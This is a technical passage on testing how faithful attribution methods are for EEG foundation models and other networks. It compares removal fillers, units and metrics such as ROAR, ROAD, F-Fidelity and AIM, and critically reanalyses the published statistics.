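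The rank correlation can't detect this problem because it compares attributions only with the effects of single removals. If two channels duplicate each other, like the dog and its reflection, removing either one alone can have no effect, and an attribution that gives both a zero gets a perfect score. Ma and Wang also removed channels cumulatively, which captures joint effects. For both classes in Mumtaz2016, CBraMod's output fell faster when they removed channels in the order given by integrated gradients than in a random order.

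Some researchers treat agreement between attribution methods as further evidence. Šarčević and Frid compared five methods and found that agreement can be partial even on one network. Gradient and perturbation methods largely agreed about which channels mattered, but a method based on Shapley values gave a noticeably different distribution. Agreement alone can't show which methods are right, because methods with similar assumptions may make the same mistakes.

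### Heartbeats and eye movements

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) checked an attribution method on a real signal with a known source. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp, so they trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats in EEG, which it did with 75% balanced accuracy. They explained its outputs with a version of LRP adapted to transformers. LRP divides a model's output among its inputs, working backwards through the network layer by layer.

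Nearly all the relevance fell on Iz, an electrode low on the back of the head and the closest one to the heart. This happened in every training run, although the sign of the attributions sometimes flipped. This result is good evidence that the method can find the clearest copy of a signal. The other electrodes may also have picked up the heartbeat, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing Iz.

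They did run a removal test on another task, in which LaBraM had to tell whether a person was clenching, or imagining clenching, the left or the right fist. The network has a single output, positive for one side and negative for the other. Removing evidence for a negative decision therefore raises the output, and the usual AOPC would count that as a failure. They corrected the sign:

adjusted AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σₖ sign(f(x)) · [ f(x) − f(xₖ) ], with k running from 1 to L

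They replaced 10 of the 64 channels, one at a time, with the recording's mean value, which is zero after average referencing. These are the averages over 596 trials:

| Removal order | Adjusted AOPC |
|---|---|
| LRP, a separate order for each trial | 0.804 |
| LRP, one order for all trials | 0.393 |
| Gradient × input, a separate order for each trial | 0.340 |
| Gradient × input, one order for all trials | 0.096 |
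| Random | 0.052 |

LRP scored about 15 times as high as the random order. The averaged map, which is what people usually look at, kept only half of that advantage. The result comes from one training run, the most successful of five. It also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.860. Removing the channels with the largest amplitudes first would be a harder baseline to beat than a random order, because flattening a strong signal changes the input more.

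The attributions also point to eye movements as a probable shortcut. Three of the five fine-tuned models did little better than guessing on new people, and models that failed this way relied heavily on electrodes around the eyes. A marker on the left or right of the screen had told people which fist to use, so their eyes may have moved towards it. The two successful models relied more on electrodes at the sides of the head, but the outermost of these are closer to brain areas associated with eye movements than to those for the hands.

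To test this, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues retrained the model 20 times in each of three conditions. Balanced accuracy averaged 66.4% with all 64 electrodes, 58.4% without ten suspected ones and 63.5% with only those ten. The ten electrodes did almost as well as all 64, which is strong evidence that they carry most of the useful signal. It is weaker evidence about where the signal comes from, because an electrode near the temple records activity from the eyes, muscles and several brain areas at once. The researchers also didn't retrain without ten other electrodes, so part of the drop to 58.4% may come from having fewer channels.

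They had the same difficulty when they trained LaBraM to predict whether a virtual-reality scene felt pleasant. The most relevant electrodes were close to face and neck muscles, so the researchers could not tell whether the model was using signals from the brain or from the muscles.

### Time windows and the 120 orderings

Removing a stretch of time from every channel at once also removes the copies at other electrodes, but the model can still use the signal before and after the gap. Neighbouring values predict each other, as in the autoregressive series, and a steady rhythm continues on both sides of the gap.

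EEG foundation models cut each channel into patches before processing it, and these patches can serve as the time windows. LaBraM's patches last one second. Other models divide the signal differently, so patch rankings can't be compared directly across models.

Ma and Wang replaced whole patches with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original. Such noise can still differ from EEG in how its power is spread across frequencies. If each noise value is independent and there are 200 values per second, which is LaBraM's input rate, 70% of the noise's power lies above 30 Hz. EEG usually has most of its power at low frequencies, so the model may respond to the noise as it would to a burst of muscle activity.

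These are the rank correlations for one class of events in TUEV, generalised periodic epileptiform discharges:

| Model | Patches | LIME | Integrated gradients | SHAP | GradientSHAP | Occlusion | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| EEGMamba | 5 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| LaBraM | 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
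| BIOT | 9 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| EEGPT | 15 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.69 | – |

One reason for these weak and inconsistent results is simple counting. Five patches have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings. If the attribution were random, each would be equally likely:

| Correlation | Orderings that do at least as well | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 of 120 | 0.017 |
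| 0.9 | 5 of 120 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 8 of 120 | 0.133 |

The two-sided value also includes orderings that are equally far in the wrong direction. With five patches, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant at the 5% level. Ma and Wang mark GradCAM's −0.90 for CBraMod as significant, but it isn't under the exact test. They probably used an approximation designed for longer lists.

They regard the four values of 0.80 for CBraMod as moderate evidence because four methods agree. But all four methods were compared with the same ranking of measured drops and may have produced the same order. If they did, the four values amount to a single result with a p-value of 0.133.

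The figures for BIOT have a different problem. Five of the six published values cannot be Spearman correlations for nine items without ties, because those are always multiples of 1/60. The values for LIME, SHAP and occlusion would fit six patches, and the other three would fit eleven. If the methods were scored on different sets of patches, that would also explain why Ma and Wang mark 0.64 as significant but not 0.77.

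Occlusion's value of −0.70 for CBraMod is surprising, because Occlusion also computes its attributions by masking. Perhaps it masked one patch in one channel at a time, while the test replaced a patch in all channels at once, and the small individual effects did not add up to the combined effect. The ranking could also have changed if Occlusion and the test used different fillers.

Periodic discharges may themselves be the hardest obstacle. They repeat, so removing one patch can leave similar discharges in the others. They also start at different points in different recordings, so there is little reason for the third patch, for example, to matter more than the fourth on average. Ma and Wang conclude that the models' attributions are more faithful for channels than for time, but the comparison can't establish this because the two results come from different datasets, with different fillers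 and numbers of units.

### Frequency bands

Doctors and neuroscientists often describe EEG by its rhythms. Alpha waves, for example, are typically strong at the back of the head when a healthy person rests. Frequency bands are therefore natural explanation units, and they are easy to state. An evaluator removes one as follows:

1. Apply a Fourier transform, which turns the signal into a sum of waves and gives each frequency an amplitude and a phase.
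2. Set the frequencies in the band to zero, or replace them.
3. Apply the inverse transform and give the resulting signal to the model.

A band-stop filter does much the same. Ma and Wang use one to calculate how much each band in each channel contributes. For healthy people in Mumtaz2016, alpha waves at the back of the head counted towards the correct class, as expected. Gamma waves also received high attributions over much of the scalp, and they suspect some of these came from muscles. They didn't report a removal test for bands, so these maps are plausible but untested. Filtering alpha out of one channel would still leave it in the neighbouring channels.

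The usual bands are far from equal in size. Background brain activity resembles pink noise, in which power is inversely proportional to frequency, and Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used pink noise to simulate it. The last column shows how such noise would divide its power between 0.5 and 45 Hz:

| Band | Range (Hz) | Width (Hz) | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 | 3.5 | 46% |
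| Theta | 4–8 | 4 | 15% |
| Alpha | 8–13 | 5 | 11% |
| Beta | 13–30 | 17 | 19% |
| Gamma | 30–45 | 15 | 9% |

Removing the delta band would take out about five times as much power as removing the gamma band, although delta is much narrower. A random baseline that matches the number of bands or their width would therefore still be unfair.

Frequency bands also depend on each other. In one recording that Kechris and colleagues analysed, a seizure produced a pattern of spikes and waves that repeated about 4.5 times a second. A repeating pattern that isn't a sine wave also contains multiples of its basic frequency, here 9, 13.5, 18 Hz and so on. A filter that removes alpha would remove the 9 Hz part and deform the spikes, even if the brain produced no alpha rhythm.

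Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, argue that such links make it inadequate to test one band at a time. Their method alters all frequencies together:

altered spectrum = M · original + (1 − M) · filler

The mask M contains a number between 0 and 1 for each part of the spectrum in each channel. The method looks for a mask that replaces as much of the spectrum as possible while keeping the prediction the same, so the values that stay near 1 mark the important parts. A small network generates the filler, and a penalty keeps it close to recordings from the most similar person in the training data.

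They tested the method on networks that distinguish positive from negative emotions. After averaging the masks over all recordings, they set either the more important or the less important half of the spectrum to zero. EEGNet's accuracy was 84.9% without the less important half and 48.5%, about chance, without the more important half. With a separate mask for each recording, the figures were 72.6% and 50.8%. An older method that replaces one band at a time with noise separated the halves much less well.

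These halves contain equal numbers of mask elements but probably not equal power. The elements are also coarse. A signal sampled 200 times per second has a spectrum 200 Hz wide, counting its mirror image, and ten elements cover it, so each is probably 20 Hz wide. The lowest would contain delta, theta, alpha and part of beta. The mask might therefore identify the right electrodes and separate slow activity from fast, but it couldn't show which of these rhythms mattered.

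The penalty made the filler more like real EEG but hardly changed the loss of accuracy in the removal test. The second result is limited evidence about the penalty's effect, because the test used zeros instead of the filler.

Frequency units can still isolate evidence that time points can't. Kechris and colleagues studied a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. Removing the top 3% of frequencies changed its estimate by 66 beats per minute, while removing the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. A steady pulse occupies few frequencies but nearly every time point, so removing equal percentages doesn't remove equal amounts of evidence. Removing random frequencies changed the estimate by 9 beats per minute, but there is no matching random baseline for time points.

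### Cells of time and frequency

A frequency band does not show when a rhythm occurred. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) combines time and frequency by cutting a signal into short overlapping windows and applying a Fourier transform to each. The result is a grid of cells, each covering one window and one narrow range of frequencies. An attribution method can mask some cells, turn the grid back into a signal and run the model on it. This suits sleep recordings, because sleep stages differ in their frequencies and change during the night.

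Chung and colleagues set conditions under which an unaltered signal can be reconstructed without loss. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, the forward and inverse transforms use the same window shape, and the inverse transform receives both phases and amplitudes. But these conditions don't ensure that a deleted cell stays empty. Most moments belong to two windows, so the neighbouring window still holds part of the deleted content, and converting the altered signal back into a grid usually puts some content back in the cell.

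Smaller cells run into a mathematical limit. A window of T seconds can separate frequencies only if they are about 1/T Hz apart:

| Window (seconds) | Frequency resolution (Hz) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |

A 0.2-second window is too short to reliably separate a theta wave at 6 Hz from an alpha wave at 10 Hz, because the theta wave completes only 1.2 cycles in that time and the alpha wave 2. Chung and colleagues use a smooth window, which makes the frequency resolution somewhat worse because it gives less weight to the edges. A one-second window separates theta from alpha well, but the explanation can't show where in that second a brief spike occurred. No window gives fine detail in both time and frequency, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which matters more.

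### Independent components

All the units so far cut up the recording as measured. ICA tries to undo the mixing instead. It assumes that

X = A · S

where X is the recording, with a row for each channel, and S contains the time courses of the sources. Each column of A is a mixing vector, which lists how strongly one source reaches each electrode. ICA knows only X. It looks for a matrix W that makes the rows of W · X as statistically independent as possible, and uses them as estimates of the sources.

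To remove component k, one subtracts its mixing vector times its time course:

altered recording = X − aₖ · sₖ

In the example with three electrodes, removing the eye movement means subtracting 0.9e from the forehead channel, 0.4e from the crown and 0.1e from the back. In theory, this removes every copy of the eye movement and leaves the brain rhythm unchanged. Removing a component also creates no flat channels, gaps or steps, so the result may still look like an ordinary recording.

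ICA components depend on assumptions that real brains don't fully meet. ICA can find no more components than there are electrodes, but the brain has far more sources. It also assumes that the sources are independent and keep the same statistical properties throughout, whereas a seizure spreads and changes. There is no exact formula for the unmixing matrix W, and different algorithms can give different answers, so components are harder to reproduce than channels. The third component of one recording may not correspond to the third component of another, so averaging attributions across people requires matching the components first.

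Kechris and colleagues used ICA to explain a transformer that detects seizures. Their version of integrated gradients gives one attribution to each value of each component. In one recording with 19 components, the first contained most of the seizure and received by far the highest attribution. Components that contained muscle activity received almost none, and the last component counted slightly against a seizure.

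They then removed the most important component, or kept only that one, and did the same with a randomly chosen component. These are the average changes in the predicted probability of a seizure:

| Component | Change when removed | Change when it alone is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution | 0.178 | 0.070 |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.440 |

The attribution clearly beats the random choice on both tests. Some of the difference may come from the components' power, so a random choice among components of similar power would be a fairer baseline.

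### Are independent components also additive?

The four numbers in this table can also be used to test whether the effects of removing components are additive. Removing the top component changes the probability by 0.178, and removing all the others changes it by 0.070. If the effects were additive, removing everything would change it by at most 0.248, and removing everything except a random component would change it by at most 0.256, which adds 0.008 for the component that stays. The actual change was 0.440, so the effects are not additive for this network.

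A look at how power behaves helps to explain why independence isn't enough. Suppose two sources with a mean of zero reach an electrode as a₁s₁ + a₂s₂. The average power of the channel is

a₁² · mean(s₁²) + a₂² · mean(s₂²) + 2a₁a₂ · mean(s₁s₂)

If the sources are independent, the last term is zero, apart from chance fluctuations in a short window. Independent components are therefore also additive for a model whose output is the average power.

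But a model might respond to the seizure's share of the total power instead. Suppose the seizure has a power of 6, muscle activity 2 and other brain activity 2. The seizure's share is 6/10, or 0.60. Removing either muscle activity or the other brain activity raises it to 0.75, a change of 0.15. Removing both raises it to 1, a change of 0.40 rather than 0.30, the sum of the two separate changes. The sources are as independent as before, and only the model's formula has changed. Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal values, so they may well respond to something more like a share than a sum.

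The measured effect of removing components also depends on the choice of output. Kechris and colleagues measured a probability, which can't rise above 1 or fall below 0. Suppose a network's internal score is −3 with neither of two components present, and each component adds 4. The scores with both, one and neither are 5, 1 and −3, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 0.993, 0.731 and 0.047. Removing one component lowers the probability by 0.262 and removing both lowers it by 0.946, although their effects on the score are additive. Ma and Wang, like Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, measured the score before conversion, which avoids this distortion.

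Two other causes are specific to the seizure test. Keeping a single component turns all 19 channels into scaled copies of one curve, unlike any real recording, so part of the 0.440 may come from this unrealistic input. ICA may also not have separated the seizure completely, since the second component in the published example contained some of it. That would explain why removing the top component lowered the probability by only 0.178 and keeping only that component lowered it by only 0.070. Either the top component or the rest was usually enough, as with the dog and its reflection.

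An evaluator can test directly for interactions by removing each component and each pair of components. With 19 components there are 171 pairs, so this takes only 190 model runs per recording. If the effect of removing a pair differs from the sum of the two single effects, the two components interact, and the evaluator can consider merging them into one unit. Running the test on both the score and the probability would show how much of the interaction comes from converting the score to a probability.

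## Images, audio and EEG: one scoring procedure for several kinds of data

Photographs, text and EEG have so far needed different fillers and different precautions. Two recent proposals, F-Fidelity and AIM, are each meant to apply one procedure to any kind of data. F-Fidelity trains the model to handle inputs with missing parts, then removes only a few parts at a time. AIM keeps every part in place and makes small changes chosen to cause wrong predictions. Both respond to problems with ROAR, the older remove-and-retrain test.

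### ROAR and its information leak

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how much of the drop in accuracy in a perturbation test can come from unfamiliar inputs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information remained in the altered photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

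ROAR therefore works like this:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Train five networks for each attribution method and percentage, and average the results.

An attribution scores higher the further accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first 12 inputs removed were uninformative. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative inputs.

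Retraining creates a new problem, however, because the new network can learn from the holes. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution puts the hole where the object was, so the hole's position reveals the answer. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good attribution gets a bad ROAR score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks that received only a map of the removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

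The leak may be worse in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), which applied ROAR to EEG. The paper averaged the attributions for each emotion within each group of participants and used the averages to choose what to remove. If all of a group's recordings for one emotion are missing the same parts, a retrained network can recognise the emotion solely from which parts are missing.

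Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD, makes the holes hard to find. It fills each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

new value = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + a little noise

If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. With a fixed filler, the ranking of eight attribution methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first was unrelated to the ranking when the least relevant were removed first (correlation −0.01). Interpolation raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar (0.84 for most relevant first and 0.94 for least relevant first), so ROAD skips retraining. This cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

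Disguising the removed areas of an image doesn't eliminate the effect of their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the area of bird photographs at random and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, although neither choice used any information about a model. Blurring existing attributions can't add information about the model either, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. An attribution method that produces compact regions may therefore look more faithful than one that produces scattered points, even if it isn't.

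### F-Fidelity: train once, then remove little

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the idea of adapting the model but separate it from the attributions:

1. Copy the model and continue its training on inputs with up to 10% of the elements masked at random. An element is a pixel, a time step or a token.
2. Take the s top-ranked elements of a test input and remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
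3. Repeat step 2 with 50 different random choices and average the loss of accuracy.
4. Do the same with the elements outside the top s.

A faithful attribution should give a large loss in step 3 and a small one in step 4. The random masks in step 1 don't depend on the class, so they can't leak class information, and the same adapted copy can be used for every attribution method. Comparing two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 67 minutes with F-Fidelity and 123 minutes with ROAR.

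The limit in step 2 matters most for large explanations. In a series of 1,000 points, an explanation of 50 points loses 25. An explanation of 400 points would lose 200, but the limit reduces this to 100, so the altered series never has more gaps than the series the copy was trained on.

To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct ranking they knew. They took one attribution and mixed in increasing amounts of noise, usually in steps from 0 to 100%. A good metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well the rankings from plain removal, ROAR, F-Fidelity and R-Fidelity correlate with that order when the important elements are removed. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that removes a random half but has neither the extra training nor the 10% limit. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 means an exact reversal (the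 paper prints these with the opposite sign).

| Data and network | Attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
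| Human activity sensors, CNN | Integrated gradients | −0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is the best or joint best in all six rows. R-Fidelity, which leaves the model unchanged, ties with it in four, so removing a random half seems to account for much of F-Fidelity's advantage. F-Fidelity's extra training helped with GradCAM and LayerCAM on CIFAR-100, and also on a dataset of boiler faults. When the unimportant elements were removed from the boiler data, the correlations were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

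The ROAR result of −0.99 means that ROAR almost always ranked noisier GradCAM maps above cleaner ones. The leak may be one reason, since a clean GradCAM map outlines the object and noise breaks up the outline. This is only a guess, because the bias toward compact holes that Song and colleagues found should have had the opposite effect.

Recovering the known ranking is also an easy test. It compares an attribution map with noisy copies of itself, whereas evaluators usually want to compare different methods. Noise changes a map's shape as well as its quality, so a metric could rank the maps correctly by responding to shape rather than quality.

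Zheng and colleagues conclude that plain removal is good enough for text. Their tests support this, but those tests used small networks and altered little of the input. With 10% of tokens masked, an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%. In the ICE experiments, which used much larger models and kept only 20% of the tokens, changing the replacement rule could reverse the conclusion.

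The adapted copy has its own weakness, because removing isolated pixels barely affects it. With 10% of pixels missing at random, the original CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the adapted copy's fell only from 73.1% to 73.0%. The copy has learned to classify images without those pixels, probably because the surrounding ones nearly determine them. The inputs in F-Fidelity therefore stay familiar to the copy partly because little information is removed. Removing patches instead of single pixels would take away more, and the procedure allows this.

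More masking during the extra training makes the copy more robust but also makes it agree less with the original model. This strengthens the objection in *ICE* to testing an adapted model.

### AIM: replacing parts with misleading values

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model fail. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) used such changes to score explanations, looking for the smallest change to a chosen set of features that alters the prediction. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik and Stephani (2024) replaced pixel removal with adversarial changes and found that SmoothGrad, a gradient method, was the best of 16 methods for images.

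Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use an adversarial copy of the input as the filler. AIM stands for adversarial information masking:

1. Add a little random noise to the input x.
2. Calculate how the model's loss (its error on the correct class) changes with each value, and move each value a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Do this ten times, keeping the total change within a limit ε. The result is the adversarial copy.
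3. Set ε so that replacing the whole input with the copy lowers accuracy to about chance.
4. Rank the units by attribution and replace a growing share of them with the corresponding values from the copy, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom.

With a mask M that is 1 for the chosen units and 0 elsewhere, the altered input is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · adversarial copy

Let A be the accuracy on untouched inputs and Z the accuracy after replacing everything. Mₖ and Lₖ are the accuracies after replacing the k-th share of the most or the least relevant units. AIM averages three quantities over shares of up to 50%:

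AOC = average of (A − Mₖ) / (A − Z)

AUC = average of (Lₖ − Z) / (A − Z)

ABC = average of (Lₖ − Mₖ) / (A − Z)

AOC is the area over the most-relevant-first curve, AUC is the area under the least-relevant-first curve, and ABC is the area between the two. Higher is better for all three. Suppose A is 0.90, Z is 0.10, and replacing a given share gives 0.30 in most-relevant-first order and 0.80 in least-relevant-first order. That share contributes 0.75 to AOC, 0.875 to AUC and 0.625 to ABC.

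Hsieh and colleagues compared this filler with zeros and with a version of ROAD extended to audio and EEG. An extension was necessary because ROAD relies on properties of images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. They used nine datasets:

- **Images:** pets, ImageNet photographs and brain scans, with three networks.
- **Audio:** spoken digits and two collections of environmental sounds, with two networks for waveforms and two for spectrograms (pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time).
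- **EEG:** imagined movements, responses to errors and responses to flickering lights, with three networks. The units were electrodes, time windows or frequency bands.

### The winner depends on the filler

These are the attribution methods that came out best. "Absolute" means that the ranking ignores plus and minus signs.

| Data and units | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | GradCAM | GradCAM |
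| Audio waveforms | Absolute gradient | Absolute integrated gradients | Absolute integrated gradients |
| Audio spectrograms | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG electrodes | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad-Squared | Absolute gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
| EEG frequency bands | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

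AIM's winner differs from the other two in all six rows, while interpolation and zeros agree in four. Some of these disagreements are trivial. On images, AIM's ABC was 0.538 for SmoothGrad-CAM++ and 0.533 for GradCAM, and gradients and SmoothGrad were nearly tied on EEG frequencies under all three fillers. Others are real reversals, as these ABC scores show:

| Units | Attribution | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
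|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio spectrograms | Gradient | 0.003 | 0.657 | 0.267 |
| Audio spectrograms | Absolute SmoothGrad | 0.431 | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| EEG electrodes | Integrated gradients | 0.010 | 0.166 | 0.500 |
| EEG electrodes | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.182 |

Signed gradients on spectrograms are the best method under interpolation and no better than chance under AIM.

To decide which filler to trust, Hsieh and colleagues ranked the attribution methods separately for each removal order and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table counts how often each filler had the highest correlation:

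| Data and units | Configurations | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Audio | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| EEG electrodes | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| EEG time windows | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| EEG frequency bands | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 48 | 30 | 10 | 8 |

AIM had the most consistent rankings overall and in 17 of the 27 EEG configurations. Its lead was clearest for electrodes, while for time windows it was the most consistent in fewer than half the comparisons. In the detailed audio results, AIM was the most consistent in nine comparisons and interpolation in one. On ImageNet, interpolation was the most consistent with all three networks.

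Consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a filler that favours the same kind of attribution in both orders produces matching rankings whether or not that attribution is faithful. Hsieh and colleagues similarly argue that interpolation can be consistent because it leaves information behind.

### Why an interpolated electrode keeps its signal

For EEG, the interpolation rule replaces an electrode's signal with a weighted average of its neighbours' signals, using ROAD's weights of 1/6 and 1/12. But neighbouring electrodes pick up the same sources, so the average still contains much of what the evaluator meant to remove.

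Suppose a brain rhythm has a strength of 1 at the removed electrode, 0.8 at its four direct neighbours and 0.7 at the four diagonal ones. The replacement then contains the rhythm with a strength of

4 · (1/6) · 0.8 + 4 · (1/12) · 0.7 ≈ 0.77

About three quarters of the rhythm is back. Now suppose that each electrode also has its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces it to

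√(4/36 + 4/144) ≈ 0.37

The rhythm was as strong as the noise in the original channel and is about twice as strong as the noise in the replacement. The network could therefore get a cleaner signal from the "removed" electrode than from the real one. The small amount of noise the rule adds would reduce this advantage but probably not cancel it.

Setting an EEG channel to zero shows more clearly than interpolation which channel the network used, but it gives the network an unfamiliar input. A network that relies on one electrode and ignores the rest would lose its evidence if that channel were set to zero, but would keep it if the channel were interpolated from its neighbours, even though interpolation adds no information that the network didn't already have.

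The other interpolation rules also leave some of the original information in the data. For a frequency band, the rule replaces the amplitudes with a smooth curve but keeps the original phases, which carry much of the timing. For a time window, it draws a random curve through three points of the original signal. This can be hard to see in the scores because all three formulas divide by A − Z, the drop in accuracy when everything is replaced. If that drop is only from 0.90 to 0.70, a fall to 0.80 counts as half of the possible damage.

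### What a random order can reveal

Hsieh and colleagues also use a random ranking to look for bias in the filler. Such a ranking contains no information, so its ABC should be close to zero, and they read a large value as a sign that the filler creates artificial differences. These are the published values:

| Data and units | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
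| Audio waveforms | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG electrodes | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG frequency bands | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

This test can't separate good fillers from bad ones, although AIM looks best on it. The reverse of a random order is also random, so the expected gap between the two orders is zero whatever the filler, as with insertion minus deletion. A filler that ruined every prediction would pass, and so would one that had no noticeable effect. Filling images with zeros gives a gap of −0.001, which is almost perfect, yet with ResNet-50 on ImageNet the two removal orders tended to rank the attribution methods in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.62.

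A gap well above zero must therefore have another cause:

- **Too few random orders.** If one random order serves for a whole dataset, the same electrodes always go first, and chance differences between electrodes don't average out.
- **A small denominator.** If replacing everything hardly lowers accuracy, dividing by A − Z magnifies chance differences.
- **Unequal selection.** For EEG frequencies, the procedure looks for a continuous band with a set share of the signal's power. High frequencies have little power, so their bands have to be wider. If the attributions are positive and the program adds them up, wide bands rank high even when the numbers are random.
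- **The calculation itself.** The three formulas imply that ABC = AOC + AUC − 1. The published image scores fit this, but many EEG scores don't. For zeros and time windows, the random order's AOC of 0.521 and AUC of 0.460 imply an ABC of −0.019, not 0.126. Averaging the absolute size of the gaps, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel, could produce such a difference.

The random order shows more clearly how much damage a filler does regardless of the ranking. On images, its AOC was 0.763 with zeros, 0.535 with interpolation and 0.527 with AIM. GradCAM's AOC with zeros was 0.762, so blanking out the parts it ranked highest did no more damage than blanking out random ones. With AIM, GradCAM's AOC was 0.724, well above that of the random order. This comparison is much better evidence for AIM over zeros on images than the gap is.

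### Information used or mere sensitivity?

A formula with three inputs shows what an adversarial filler measures:

output = 3x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃

Let the inputs be 0.2, 2 and 0.1, which gives an output of 2.3, and let the adversarial copy change each input by up to 0.5:

| Input | Weight | Value | Fall with zero | Fall with adversarial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
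| x₃ | −3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

Most of the output comes from x₂, and replacing inputs with zero ranks it first. The adversarial filler ranks it last because changing it by 0.5 has little effect. In a formula like this, the fall in output when an input is set to zero equals the gradient times the input, as do integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The fall with an adversarial value is proportional to the absolute gradient. Each filler therefore gives the highest scores to attributions that calculate the same quantity.

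Real networks aren't linear, but the results for audio and EEG mostly fit this pattern. In all five settings, the method that scored best under AIM was a version of the gradient without multiplication by the input. When zeros were used instead, a version of integrated gradients scored best in three of the five. AIM therefore seems to favor methods that find where a network is sensitive. This is useful to someone worried about small disturbances, but it is different from finding which parts of the input produced the prediction.

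The formula also explains why signs matter. A signed gradient ranks x₁ first, x₂ second and x₃ last. The adversarial values for x₁ and x₃ do equal damage, so the two removal orders start with the same fall and the method looks useless, much as signed gradients did on spectrograms. The least relevant input is somewhere in the middle of a signed ranking, and the strongest evidence against the prediction is at the bottom. One way to deal with this is to report scores for two rankings, as *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) does for a language model that detects dementia from transcripts. One ranks the tokens that count towards dementia, and the other ranks by absolute attribution.

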